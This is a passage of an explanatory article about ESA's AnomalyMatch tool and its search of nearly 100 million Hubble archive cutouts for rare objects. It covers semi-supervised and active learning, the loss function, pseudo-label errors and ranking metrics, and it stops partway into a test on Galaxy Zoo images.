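# AnomalyMatch and the search for rare objects in the Hubble archive

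## The January 2026 announcement and why rare objects are hard to find

AnomalyMatch is software for finding rare objects in very large collections of astronomical images. Pablo Gómez, David O'Ryan and two colleagues built it at the European Space Agency (ESA), and O'Ryan and Gómez ran it on images from the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. ESA announced the result on 27 January 2026. According to ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), the software searched nearly 100 million small images in two and a half days, and the search found nearly 1,400 anomalous objects, more than 800 of them new to the scientific literature.

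Most of the objects were galaxies colliding or merging. Many others were gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a foreground galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into an arc or a ring. There were also jellyfish galaxies, which trail tentacles of gas, and planet-forming disks seen edge-on. Several dozen objects fitted no known class. O'Ryan and Gómez found these objects by looking through the images the software ranked highest. NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* gives the total as "more than 1,300", while ESA gives it as nearly 1,400.

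In *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026), on its main website, ESA described the research paper as "published today", but it had come out about six weeks earlier. The first preprint of the paper, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, went online on 6 May 2025, more than eight months before the press release. The journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics* received the manuscript on 14 May, accepted it on 13 October and published it as article A227 of volume 704, which the journal's *Volume 704* (2025) lists as the December 2025 issue. The Debrief's *Hundreds of Anomalous Celestial Objects Hidden in Hubble Space Telescope Data* gives the publication date as 16 December 2025. Scientific American's *AI reveals 800 never-before-seen 'cosmic anomalies' in old Hubble images*, which covered the January announcement, also places publication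 in the previous month.

### The archive, the cutouts and the word "anomaly"

Hubble is a joint project of NASA and ESA and has been in orbit since 1990. The Hubble Legacy Archive collects its observations, processed and ready for scientific use. Astronomers took each image for a particular purpose, but a camera records everything in its field of view, so a picture of one galaxy usually has many others in the background. O'Ryan and Gómez point out in *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (2026), their popular account in CERN Courier, that the archive is full of things nobody was aiming at. A search of old, public data could therefore still find something new.

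AnomalyMatch searched cutouts, small square pictures each centred on one entry in a catalogue of sources, rather than whole Hubble images. O'Ryan and other colleagues had made these cutouts for a study published in 2023, from images that one of Hubble's cameras took through one filter. Each cutout measures 150 by 150 pixels and covers 7.5 arcseconds of sky on each side. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so about 240 cutouts laid edge to edge would span the full Moon. The cutouts are greyscale, so they lack colour, which is one of the better ways to tell a lensed background galaxy from an ordinary spiral arm. They are also compressed, with some loss of quality, to save storage space.

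O'Ryan and Gómez define an anomaly as an astrophysical object whose morphology (its visible shape and structure) deviates notably from that of the general population. Their preprint used a looser definition, any object with the "characteristics of an outlier". The journal version tied the definition to shape, which excludes a galaxy with bizarre chemistry but a normal outline. An anomaly in this sense need not be unexplained. A pair of merging galaxies counts as one, even though astronomers understand mergers fairly well and have catalogued thousands of them. The definition has no cut-off, so the person looking must judge which shapes deviate "notably", and this judgement affects every count that follows.

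Astronomers look for such objects because many of them are natural experiments. A gravitational lens lets astronomers measure the foreground galaxy's mass, including its dark matter, and magnifies a background galaxy that would otherwise be too small and faint to study. A jellyfish galaxy shows what happens to a galaxy's gas when the galaxy moves through the hot, thin gas that fills a galaxy cluster.

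### Searching by accident, by expert and by crowd

Many of the strangest objects in astronomy were found by accident. *In search of the weirdest galaxies in the Universe* (2020) gives the example of pulsars, stellar remnants that emit regular radio pulses. Their discoverers could easily have dismissed the signal as a fault, but they recognised it as something new because they knew their equipment well and kept an open mind. A more recent example is Hanny's Voorwerp, a glowing cloud of gas next to the spiral galaxy IC 2497. A Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny noticed it while classifying pictures for Galaxy Zoo, a project in which members of the public sort galaxies by shape. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), she was not the first volunteer to see the object, but she was the first to ask about it. Chance discovery requires someone to look at the right picture and question what they see, and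 there is no way of knowing how often people see a rare object without questioning it. As surveys grow, people look at a smaller share of the images for long enough to notice anything unusual.

Experts can instead search the images deliberately, as Pawase, Courbin and colleagues (2012) did for Hubble in *A seven square degrees survey for galaxy-scale gravitational lenses*. One team member inspected every image taken up to August 2011 with the same camera and filter that AnomalyMatch would later draw on, except for regions near the plane of the Milky Way and one large field that others had already searched. A program divided each frame into blocks of 500 by 500 pixels and displayed them one at a time, so the team member could inspect seven to ten frames an hour. The images covered about six square degrees in roughly 2,000 frames, which at that pace would have taken about 200 to 280 hours.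 The search yielded 40 new lens candidates, and a colleague found nine more in images from a second camera.

That is a respectable yield, but the team was looking for one kind of object and kept only convincing cases. They described their sample as nearly pure but incomplete. Even so, 12 of the 49 candidates had shapes that fit a lens but also fit something else, such as a ring galaxy, a merger or a chain galaxy (a single galaxy that looks like a line of bright clumps). Even experts cannot always tell what a faint object is. Inspection by eye is also too slow for the 99.6 million cutouts. A person who spent one second on each would need about 27,700 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work, and a second is not long enough to judge a difficult image.

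Volunteers can share that work. Galaxy Zoo has had hundreds of thousands of participants, and *Gems of the Galaxy Zoos* (2022) describes a programme that used Hubble to take a closer look at unusual galaxies they had found. One volunteer's classification is not very reliable, so projects collect many for each image. Lochner and Bassett, in *Astronomaly* (2020), worked with a Galaxy Zoo collection of 61,578 galaxies, each classified by at least 40 people. Forty classifications of each Hubble cutout would come to about four billion. The Galaxy Zoo volunteers were also asked whether anything about each galaxy was "odd", and they applied the word to a very wide range of objects.

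The volunteer project reported in *Hubble Asteroid Hunter* (Garvin, Kruk and colleagues, 2022) is the most relevant because it used Hubble's own archive. Between June 2019 and August 2020, 11,482 volunteers examined 145,396 pictures, with ten people viewing each. Their main task was to spot asteroid trails, but the organisers also asked them to use the project's forum to tag any gravitational lenses they noticed. The volunteers tagged 2,354 pictures, and three members of the team reviewed these and narrowed them to 417 distinct lens candidates. Of these, 165 were the intended targets of Hubble's observations, and 54 of the other 252 were already in the literature. The team graded 45 of the 198 new candidates as almost certain, 74 as highly probable and 79 as possible.

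ESA/Hubble's release states that volunteer projects are "no match" for archives the size of Hubble's. This is a bit unfair to Garvin and colleagues, whose volunteers got through most of two decades of Hubble images. They did so by looking at large pictures, typically about 100 arcseconds across and containing tens of objects. A picture that size covers some 180 times the area of an AnomalyMatch cutout, and a small arc in its corner is easy to miss. Experts also had to check every tag.

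The release also claims that nobody had systematically searched the archive for anomalies before, which seems right for anomalies of every kind at once but not for lenses or mergers. Pawase and colleagues, and then Garvin and colleagues, had already searched much of the same material for lenses, and O'Ryan's 2023 study had searched these very cutouts for merging galaxies. Mergers and lenses are the two largest recognised classes in the AnomalyMatch results, so a good part of the search repeated earlier searches with a different method.

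### What a neural network needs, and why rare objects do not supply it

A computer can examine 100 million cutouts quickly enough, but getting it to recognise the interesting ones is harder.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A computer stores a cutout as a grid of 22,500 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats these steps on the results through many layers until only one or a few numbers are left. In AnomalyMatch, the final output is an anomaly score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the image looks more like an anomaly.

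Training sets the network's weights. It usually relies on labelled images, for which a person has recorded the right answer, in this case "anomaly" or "nominal" (an ordinary image). The network computes a score for each labelled image, a formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the network should also give sensible scores to images that were not used in training. This is called supervised learning when every training image has a label. At the start of the Hubble search, nearly all of the 99.6 million cutouts were unlabelled.

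Supervised learning works well with thousands of labelled examples, but rare objects often don't have that many. Published samples of edge-on planet-forming disks contain no more than 25 objects, and samples of jellyfish galaxies rarely exceed 200. Even for strong gravitational lenses, which astronomers have searched for over decades, Garvin and colleagues put the number of confirmed cases in 2022 at only about a thousand. With so few examples, a network can fit accidental features of the training images, such as a particular background or brightness, and then do badly on new ones. In *AnomalyMatch*, the companion paper that describes the tool, Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025) give this scarcity as the reason supervised methods are often not feasible for finding anomalies. Having experts label more images at random does not help much either, since nearly all of those images would be ordinary.

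The other problem is that ordinary images far outnumber rare ones, which would be true even if labels were plentiful. Precision and completeness show how this affects a search. Precision is the share of selected images that are true anomalies. Completeness, also called recall, is the share of all true anomalies in the collection that the search selects.

Suppose, for illustration, that one cutout in 10,000 shows an anomaly. A collection of 100 million cutouts then contains 10,000 anomalies. A network that flags 90% of the anomalies and 1% of the ordinary images would find 9,000 anomalies, a completeness of 90%. It would also flag about a million ordinary images, so its precision would be roughly 0.9%, and an astronomer checking the selection would see more than a hundred ordinary images for every anomaly. To reach 50% precision while still finding 9,000 anomalies, the network could wrongly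 flag only about one ordinary image in 11,000.

Accuracy, the share of all images that the network gets right, hides this problem. In the same example, a program that labeled every image "nominal" would be right 99.99% of the time and find no rare objects. The imbalance also hampers training, because weights that give every image a low score already produce a very small average error.

Real searches have had this problem. Garvin and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 1 to 3% of the lens candidates selected by software turned out to be highly probable lenses. Those figures date from 2018 and 2019, and networks have improved since, but lenses are still so rare that even a low error rate can produce more false candidates than real ones. This is the main reason people still inspect what the software selects.

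An astronomer can sort all the images by score and inspect them from the top, stopping when time runs out or the finds become too sparse. The scores do not need to be probabilities for this to work. O'Ryan and Gómez did not calibrate AnomalyMatch's scores, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the object is an anomaly. They set no minimum score and used only the ranking.

Going further down such a list can only raise completeness, but it usually lowers precision. Precision is easier to measure, because researchers can inspect the selected images and count how many show real anomalies, as O'Ryan and Gómez did with the top of their ranking. Completeness also depends on the anomalies that the search missed. Nobody knows how many anomalies the 99.6 million cutouts contain, so the fraction that the Hubble search found can't be calculated. Completeness can be measured directly only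 on smaller image collections that people have already labelled in full.

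## How AnomalyMatch learns from a handful of labelled images

AnomalyMatch makes up for the shortage of labels in two ways. It uses semi-supervised learning, which trains its network on unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. It also uses active learning, in which a person labels the images that the network ranks highest and retrains it on the larger set. Most of the training method comes from FixMatch, which researchers at Google published in 2020 for ordinary photographs. Gómez and his ESA colleague Gabriele Meoni adapted FixMatch to satellite images in 2021 under the name MSMatch. AnomalyMatch adapts the method to rare objects and adds a labelling interface.

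### Two classes and a small network

The network sorts images into two classes, anomaly and nominal. Ring galaxies, lenses and mergers all count as anomalies, so a person can label an odd image without knowing what it shows. A few labelled anomalies are enough to start with, whereas a network with a separate class for every type would need a few of each. However, the anomaly class has no typical member, and Gómez and colleagues list this among the method's limitations because a single class may not be able to cover very different anomalies. The Hubble search gives some reason for optimism, because it began with three images of edge-on planet-forming disks and soon found mergers and lenses too.

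The user's labels also determine what counts as an anomaly. An image spoiled by a faulty detector is rare and looks strange, so a program that searches for statistical outliers might well rank it near the top. An AnomalyMatch user can label it nominal to train the network to treat it like any other uninteresting image.

The network is EfficientNet-Lite0, a convolutional network whose layers slide small filters across the image and respond to a pattern, such as an edge or a curve, wherever it occurs. Tan and Le introduced the original family in *EfficientNet* (2019). They found that adding more filters to each layer soon stops improving accuracy if nothing else changes. They therefore enlarged their networks with a single setting, φ, which multiplies the number of layers by α^φ, the number of filters per layer by β^φ and the image resolution by γ^φ, where α, β and γ are constants.

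Google later made five "Lite" versions for phones. Liu (2020), in *Higher accuracy on vision models with EfficientNet-Lite*, described how Google's engineers removed or replaced the parts that phone chips handle badly. AnomalyMatch uses the smallest version, Lite0. *EfficientNet Lite backbones*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library Keras, lists Lite0 with 3.41 million weights and with depth and width at their starting values, which makes it the family's base model. A small network is well suited to scoring 100 million images.

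Even so, 3.41 million weights are far too many to set from a handful of examples. AnomalyMatch therefore starts from weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs of everyday things. The filters for edges, curves and textures that are useful for these photographs are also useful for galaxies, even though galaxies look nothing like everyday things. Training on the astronomical images then adjusts every layer, and a penalty on large weights (weight decay) discourages the network from fitting the few labelled images too closely.

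The classes are imbalanced even among the labelled images. O'Ryan and Gómez began with three labelled anomalies and 128 labelled nominal images. If a program drew 16 of these at random for each training step, about two steps in three would include no anomaly. AnomalyMatch therefore oversamples the rarer class, drawing it more often than its share of the images. If it drew both classes equally often, then over 200 steps the network would train on each anomaly more than 500 times and each nominal image about 12 times. Oversampling repeats the same few images without adding information, and a network can easily memorise an image it trains on 500 times. This is one reason the program alters the images each time it uses them.

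### How the network learns from unlabelled images

FixMatch combines two older ideas. In pseudo-labelling, the network's own answer serves as the label for an unlabelled image. In consistency regularisation, training pushes the network to give the same answer for different versions of one picture. A single training step in AnomalyMatch works as follows, with the default numbers that Gómez and colleagues give in the software's public instructions:

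1. The program draws 16 labelled images, alters each one slightly, and compares the network's scores with the labels.
2. It draws 80 unlabelled images and makes two copies of each, one weakly altered and one strongly altered.
3. The network scores the weakly altered copies. An image with a score of 0.95 or more gets the pseudo-label "anomaly", and an image with a score of 0.05 or less gets the pseudo-label "nominal". The program ignores all the others for this step.
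4. The network scores the strongly altered copies of the images that received a pseudo-label, and the program compares these scores with the pseudo-labels.
5. The program shifts all the weights slightly to reduce both kinds of error.

The pseudo-label is a definite class, so a score of 0.97 becomes "anomaly", as if it were 1. The program uses each pseudo-label for only one step, and works out a new one from the network's current weights if the image comes up again.

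The network can learn from its own answers because the strongly altered copy of an image is harder to classify than the weakly altered one. If both copies were the same, training would mostly make the network more confident in what it already predicts. Suppose the network has come to associate anomalies with a particular background brightness because the few labelled ones happened to share it. A weakly altered copy keeps that brightness and scores highly. The strong alteration may change the brightness, and if the score then falls, the loss rises. Over many images, training shifts the weights towards features that survive in both copies, such as the curve of an arc.

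*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten equal classes. With four labelled images per class, the method classified 88.6% of the test images correctly, compared with about 35% for a network trained on the same 40 labels alone. *MSMatch* (Gómez and Meoni, 2021) found a similar gap in satellite pictures of ten kinds of land, such as forest, river and industrial area. With five labels per class, its network reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when trained without the unlabelled images. With 300 labels per class, the gap shrank to about four percentage points (98.1% and 93.9%), so unlabelled images help most when labels are scarce.

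These large gains don't carry over directly to an archive search. Each class made up a substantial share of both collections, so a random batch of unlabelled images contained plenty of every class. Accuracy also depended heavily on which images were labelled. When Sohn and colleagues trained with one labelled image per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% depending on the images and the run. When they deliberately picked typical examples, the median was 78%. When they picked the least typical ones, training failed and accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Someone looking for rare objects can seldom be selective about the first few examples, and may not know which ones are typical.

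### Weak and strong alterations

The weak alterations are horizontal flips and slight random crops. They leave the object intact, so the network's prediction for the weakly altered copy should be about as good as for the original. MSMatch used flips and shifts of up to 12.5% of the image's width or height. Gómez and Meoni also tried crops in MSMatch but had trouble keeping training stable, which may be why AnomalyMatch uses only slight crops.

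For the strong alterations, AnomalyMatch uses RandAugment, which picks a few operations at random from a list for each image. Gómez and colleagues started from the operations in MSMatch. The table lists the operations they name for AnomalyMatch, with the ranges from MSMatch.

| Operation | What it does to the image | Range in MSMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Turns it | up to 30° either way |
| Translation | Shifts it sideways or up and down | up to 30% of its width or height |
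| Shearing | Slants it, so that a square becomes a parallelogram | up to 0.3 either way |
| Brightness | Darkens it | 5% to 95% of the original |
| Contrast | Fades it towards uniform grey | 5% to 95% of the original |
| Sharpness | Blurs it | 0.05 (very blurred) to 0.95 (almost the original) |
| Posterisation | Reduces the number of brightness levels | from 256 levels down to as few as 16 |
| Solarisation | Inverts all pixels brighter than some threshold | any threshold |

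MSMatch also adjusted contrast automatically, evened out the spread of brightness values, and changed the colour balance. Changing the colour balance would have no effect on the greyscale Hubble cutouts.

These operations were designed for everyday photographs, and some suit astronomy better than others. Rotation is harmless because the sky has no natural "up". Shearing by 0.3 turns a round galaxy into an ellipse about a quarter shorter in one direction than in the other, which doesn't matter much for finding mergers but could matter for finding perfect rings. Heavy blurring or darkening can erase a faint arc, and training would then push the network to answer "anomaly" for a picture that no longer shows one. It is hard to say how much harm this does, but because the operations are chosen at random, many copies keep the important features.

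The split between weak and strong copies matters a great deal, as Sohn and colleagues found when they changed it on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. When they used strongly altered images to produce the pseudo-labels, training broke down early. When they used unaltered images instead, the network overfitted to its own pseudo-labels. When they altered both copies weakly, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, compared with 95.16% for the standard arrangement.

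### The loss, with a worked example

The loss is the number that training tries to make smaller. In AnomalyMatch it has two parts, one for the labelled images and one for the unlabelled ones:

L = L_sup + λ · L_unsup

The factor λ sets how much the unlabelled part counts. Gómez and colleagues set it to 1, so the two parts simply add up.

Both parts use the same measure of error, the binary cross-entropy. For a label y, which is 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a nominal image, and a score p, it is

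H(y, p) = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each image. The loss is −ln p for an anomaly and −ln(1 − p) for a nominal image, so it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows steeply as the probability approaches 0. An anomaly with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while one with a score of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

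The labelled part is the average cost of the B labelled images in the batch:

L_sup = (1/B) · Σ H(yᵢ, pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the score of the weakly altered copy of labelled image i. The unlabelled part is an average over μB images, where μ is the number of unlabelled images for each labelled one:

L_unsup = (1/μB) · Σ mⱼ · H(ŷⱼ, sⱼ)

In this formula, ŷⱼ is the pseudo-label from the weak copy of image j, and sⱼ is the score of its strong copy. The switch mⱼ is 1 if the network was at least 95% confident about the weak copy and 0 otherwise. By default, B is 16 and μ is 5, so μB is 80.

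A toy batch of two labelled and three unlabelled images shows how this works.

| Image | Score of weak copy | Score of strong copy | Label or pseudo-label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled anomaly | 0.70 | none | anomaly | −ln 0.70 = 0.36 |
| Labelled nominal image | 0.20 | none | nominal | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 |
| Unlabelled image 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 | anomaly | −ln 0.60 = 0.51 |
| Unlabelled image 2 | 0.80 | any | none | 0 |
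| Unlabelled image 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | nominal | −ln 0.90 = 0.11 |

The labelled part of the loss is (0.36 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.29. The unlabelled part is (0.51 + 0 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.21, and the total loss is 0.50. Unlabelled image 2 has a score of 0.80, which is too uncertain for a pseudo-label, so it adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the division by three.

Because of that last detail, the labelled images determine almost everything early in training, when the network is rarely 95% confident. If only one of 80 unlabelled images passes the threshold, with a loss of 0.51, the unlabelled part of the total loss is 0.51 / 80, or about 0.006. As the network improves, more unlabelled images pass and their influence grows. Sohn and colleagues note that earlier methods had to raise λ gradually by hand to get this effect, whereas FixMatch produces it automatically.

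Averaging the two parts separately also keeps the weight of the labelled images the same, however many unlabelled ones the program draws. A single average over all 96 images would give the 80 unlabelled ones up to five-sixths of the weight.

After each step, AnomalyMatch also updates a running average of the network's weights, in which the newest values count for 1%. This smooths out the jumps from one small batch to the next. Other settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the strength of the weight decay, follow MSMatch and a later version of it. Borrowing them was sensible, because a user with three labelled anomalies has none to spare for tuning. But Sohn and colleagues found that with few labels, a weight decay ten times too large or too small could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

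### The labelling loop

A user starts with a folder of images and a short file that lists which are anomalies and which are nominal. The interface runs in a web browser, on the user's computer or on Datalabs, ESA's online computing platform. Two sliders set how many training steps to run and how many unlabelled images to use, and a "Train" button starts training.

When training ends, the network scores the pool of unlabelled images and the interface shows the one with the highest score. The user can adjust the brightness and contrast, then press "Anomalous" or "Nominal" to add the image to the labelled set. A "Remember" button saves an interesting object to a separate list for later study. The user can go through as many images as they like before pressing "Train" again, and can undo a mistaken label. The program saves the scores after each round, so the user can check how an image's score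 has changed.

If the user sets aside some labelled images for testing, the interface also plots how well the network separates the two classes and shows the test images the network gets most wrong. However, images kept for testing can't be used for training, which is a drawback when there are only a few labelled anomalies.

When only one image in 10,000 is an anomaly, the main shortage is of anomalies, so it is practical to start from the top of the ranking, where a user is most likely to find them. False alarms collect there too, so the user can also label as nominal the ordinary images that the network currently mistakes for anomalies. These labels teach the network more than another random star field would. Many active-learning systems instead select the images the network is least certain of, since those labels should teach it the most.

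According to Gómez and colleagues, one or two labels are often enough to get rid of a whole type of unwanted image. If pictures with a detector fault keep appearing near the top, for example, the user can label one of them nominal and retrain. The new label lowers that picture's score and, because the network responds to shared features, the scores of similar pictures. Those that fall below 0.05 receive nominal pseudo-labels, which help lower the scores of the rest. One label from a person can therefore lead to dozens of pseudo-labels. Gómez and colleagues attribute the quick effect to semi-supervised learning, which seems plausible for a fault that looks much the same every time. A more varied type of unwanted image, such as spiral arms that resemble lensed arcs, should take more labels.

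At the default settings, one round of 200 steps uses 16,000 unlabelled images, counting repeats. If the unlabelled pool is much larger than that, the network trains on most of its images rarely or never, but a small pool may contain no anomalies for the user to find. The program also resizes every picture to a fixed number of pixels, and shrinking can erase the fine structure that makes an object unusual. According to the software's instructions, images should be no smaller than 96 by 96 pixels.

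Once the rankings look good, the user presses "Evaluate Search Dir" and the program scores every image in the full collection. This stage needs no further labels or training. The output is a table of file names and anomaly scores.

### When a confident answer is wrong

The mechanism that spreads correct labels can also spread errors. Suppose the network gives an ordinary spiral galaxy a score of 0.96 because its outer arm looks like a lensed arc. The network then trains on the galaxy with the pseudo-label "anomaly" and may score it 0.98 next time. Other spirals with similar arms can then pass the 0.95 threshold and reinforce the mistake. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. As a network fits its own errors, it becomes more confident in them and harder to correct.

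The problem gets worse as labels get scarcer, as *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found by measuring how many pseudo-labels were correct at the end of training. Part of the reason is how programs assemble their batches. Arazo and colleagues point out that if 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set are labelled, a random batch of 100 would contain about one labelled image, too few to correct the network's errors. They therefore guaranteed a minimum number of labelled images in every batch. AnomalyMatch does this automatically, with 16 labelled images in each step.

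The 0.95 threshold is another safeguard, though some wrong labels still pass it. When Sohn and colleagues lowered it to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, every unlabelled image received a pseudo-label, and 6.4% of these labels were wrong at the end of training. At 0.95, about 98% of the images received one, and 3.5% of those labels were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the wrong labels to 2.1% but did not improve accuracy on the test images.

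An archive search is harder than these tests because real anomalies are scarce. If one image in 10,000 is an anomaly, the 16,000 unlabelled images in a default round include one or two. If the network confidently mistakes one ordinary image in 1,000 for an anomaly, the round will also produce about 16 false ones. The network can therefore learn a lot from the unlabelled images about what ordinary images look like but very little about anomalies, so nearly all of its reliable information about anomalies has to come from the person.

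Experiments with classes of unequal size suggest that FixMatch more often makes the opposite error and puts rare objects in a common class. In *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022), where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, FixMatch's pseudo-labels were heavily biased towards the common classes. *CReST* (2021) reports that FixMatch missed many images from the rare classes, but was right about 98% of the time when it assigned an image to one of the two rarest. *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment* (2024) describes this combination of low completeness and high precision as common for rare classes.

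Missing rare objects harms a ranked search less than false positives do, since the top of the list stays clean and the missed objects lie further down. Changing how often each class appears in training can recover some of them. *Rethinking Re-Sampling in Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that such a scheme raised the share of the rarest class that FixMatch found from 37.2% to 68.6%, while the share for the most common class fell only from 98.3% to 94.4%. This is decent evidence for oversampling in general. But anomalies in the Hubble archive may be far rarer than any class in these experiments, and AnomalyMatch oversamples only its labelled images, so the unlabelled ones remain as imbalanced as the archive.

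The labelling loop is well suited to catching false anomalies. They have high scores, so the user sees them first, and once the user labels one nominal, it is used as a labelled image in every later round without having to pass a confidence threshold. The user can also correct these errors early, after a few hundred training steps. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* found that accurate pseudo-labels help most near the start of training, before errors have built up. MSMatch, by comparison, ran for 500,000 steps on its main satellite collection without a break for human correction. Gómez and colleagues chose short rounds mainly because longer ones did slightly worse in their tests.

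The loop helps much less with anomalies that the network confidently classifies as nominal. These rank at the bottom, where the user has little reason to look, and each nominal pseudo-label can push them lower. The interface can show the lowest scores first, but a few missed anomalies among thousands of ordinary images are about as hard to find as in the original archive. In one of the tool's tests, ring galaxies received low scores, probably because the training set had no examples of them. The user can fix this by adding a known ring galaxy to the labelled set, but only if they already know that ring galaxies are worth looking for.

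The loop also depends on the user's judgement. Training gives wrong labels the same weight as right ones, and when labelled anomalies are few, oversampling increases the effect of each mistake. If one of three labelled anomalies is really an ordinary galaxy, a third of what the network learns from labelled anomalies is wrong. Gómez and colleagues did not test how labelling mistakes affect the tool, but they expect it to lose some accuracy in real use, where ambiguous objects make such mistakes likely.

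## Tests on image sets where the right answers are known

Gómez and colleagues tested AnomalyMatch on three collections in which people had already labelled every image: everyday photographs, galaxies sorted into four shapes, and galaxies that Galaxy Zoo volunteers had voted on. They posted their first results in May 2025 and revised them before the journal *RAS Techniques and Instruments* accepted the paper in June 2026. The accepted version has new numbers and adds the Galaxy Zoo test, but parts of its text still match the old numbers and disagree with the tables in several places.

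### Three measures of a ranking

Each test ends with a ranked list of images, and the measures describe how close to the top the anomalies are. The simplest measure, precision in the top 1%, is the share of the highest-scoring 1% of images that are true anomalies.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers the whole list. Going down the list from the top, one can plot the share of all anomalies passed so far (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of all nominal images passed so far (the false positive rate, FPR). AUROC is the area under this curve:

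AUROC = ∫ TPR d(FPR)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly ranks above a randomly chosen nominal image. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has about 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses precision and recall (another name for completeness):

AUPRC = ∫ precision d(recall)

*Resolving power* (2023) interprets AUPRC as the average precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the collection. An AUPRC of 0.2 is therefore no better than chance if one image in five is an anomaly, but very good if one in 1,000 is.

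In a ranked list of ten images with anomalies in first and fifth place, there are 16 ways to pair an anomaly with a nominal image. The anomaly ranks higher in 13 of them, so AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Precision is 1/1 at the first anomaly and 2/5 at the second, so AUPRC, the average of the two, is 0.70. If each nominal image is replaced with ten that have nearly the same score, AUROC stays at 0.81, but the second anomaly drops to 32nd place, where precision is 2/32, and AUPRC falls to 0.53.

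Lochner and Bassett did not use AUROC to test Astronomaly because ordinary images tend to dominate it when anomalies are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the related complaint that AUROC is too optimistic for rare classes, correctly noting that its meaning as a probability does not depend on how rare the class is. However, an AUROC of 0.95 still means that an average of 5% of the ordinary images rank above an anomaly, which is about 3,000 images in a collection of 60,000 and five million in a collection of 100 million. Someone who can inspect only a few thousand images needs to know how many of the top-ranked ones are anomalies, and AUPRC and the top-1% precision are better guides to that.

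### A program in place of the user

In the standard design, the network trained for three cycles of 100 steps each. A program with access to the correct labels replaced the human labeller. After a cycle, it added 20 labelled images to the training set for the next one, taking the ten highest-scoring true anomalies and the ten highest-scoring nominal images. After the third cycle, the network scored all the remaining unlabelled images, and Gómez and colleagues calculated their measures from that ranking.

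This simulated user never makes a mistake and always finds ten anomalies, however far down the list they are. Gómez and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. A real user might have to look through hundreds of ordinary images to find ten anomalies, or might never find that many. The figure of 20 labels per cycle therefore understates the work of a real search, especially in the first cycle, when the ranking is at its worst.

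### Everyday photographs and four shapes of galaxy

miniImageNet is a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, taken from the much larger ImageNet. Gómez and colleagues chose five of the classes (piano, hourglass, guitar, printer and orange) and ran a separate test for each, with that class as the anomaly and the other 99 as nominal. Anomalies thus made up 1% of the images. Training began with five labelled anomalies and 495 labelled nominal images.

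Averaged over the five classes, AUROC was 0.96 and precision in the top 1% was 76%. Since anomalies also made up about 1% of the collection, a person who inspected the top 1% would have found roughly three-quarters of them. Precision for individual classes ranges from 73% to 81% in the paper's text, but from 69% to 79% in its table.

The results are strong, but Gómez and colleagues warn that pre-training on ImageNet may have inflated them. The network had probably already learned to recognise pianos and oranges during pre-training, perhaps from the same photographs, but it had no such training on jellyfish galaxies. The test is decent evidence that the method can handle a class that makes up 1% of a collection, but weak evidence that five labels are enough for an unfamiliar kind of object.

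GalaxyMNIST consists of galaxy pictures, 64 by 64 pixels each, which Galaxy Zoo volunteers sorted into four shapes. Each shape makes up a quarter of the collection. The tests treated each shape in turn as the anomaly. Each test started with ten labelled anomalies and 30 labelled nominal images.

| Shape treated as the anomaly | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 1% | Anomalies in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
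| Smooth and round | 0.98 | 0.95 | 100% | 998 |
| Smooth and cigar-shaped | 0.74 | 0.51 | 79% | 643 |
| Edge-on disk | 0.89 | 0.74 | 97% | 851 |
| Spiral without a central bar | 0.94 | 0.89 | 100% | 988 |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.77 | 94% | 870 |

AnomalyMatch did much worse on cigar-shaped galaxies than on the other classes. These smooth, elongated galaxies look like thin streaks, as do flat disks seen from the side, and Gómez and colleagues attribute the weak result to confusion between the two classes. Rare objects can also have common look-alikes, such as spiral arms that resemble lensed arcs, so this result may be a better guide to a difficult search than the average.

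The text also reports perfect precision in the top 0.1% for three of the four shapes, but the table shows it for only two. This hardly matters, because the top 0.1% was only nine images, and eight of them were correct for each of the other two shapes. A larger problem is that each class makes up a quarter of GalaxyMNIST and so is not rare. Gómez and colleagues consider the dataset more a test of classification than of anomaly detection.

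### Galaxies that volunteers found odd

The third test is the closest to a real search for strange galaxies. It uses the same 61,578 Galaxy Zoo 2 images that Lochner and Bassett used. An image counts as an anomaly if more than 90% of the volunteers who classified it said there was something odd about it. The 924 anomalies (1.5% of the images) include mergers, ring galaxies, overlapping galaxies and faulty images, so the anomaly class is far more varied than a class such as "piano".

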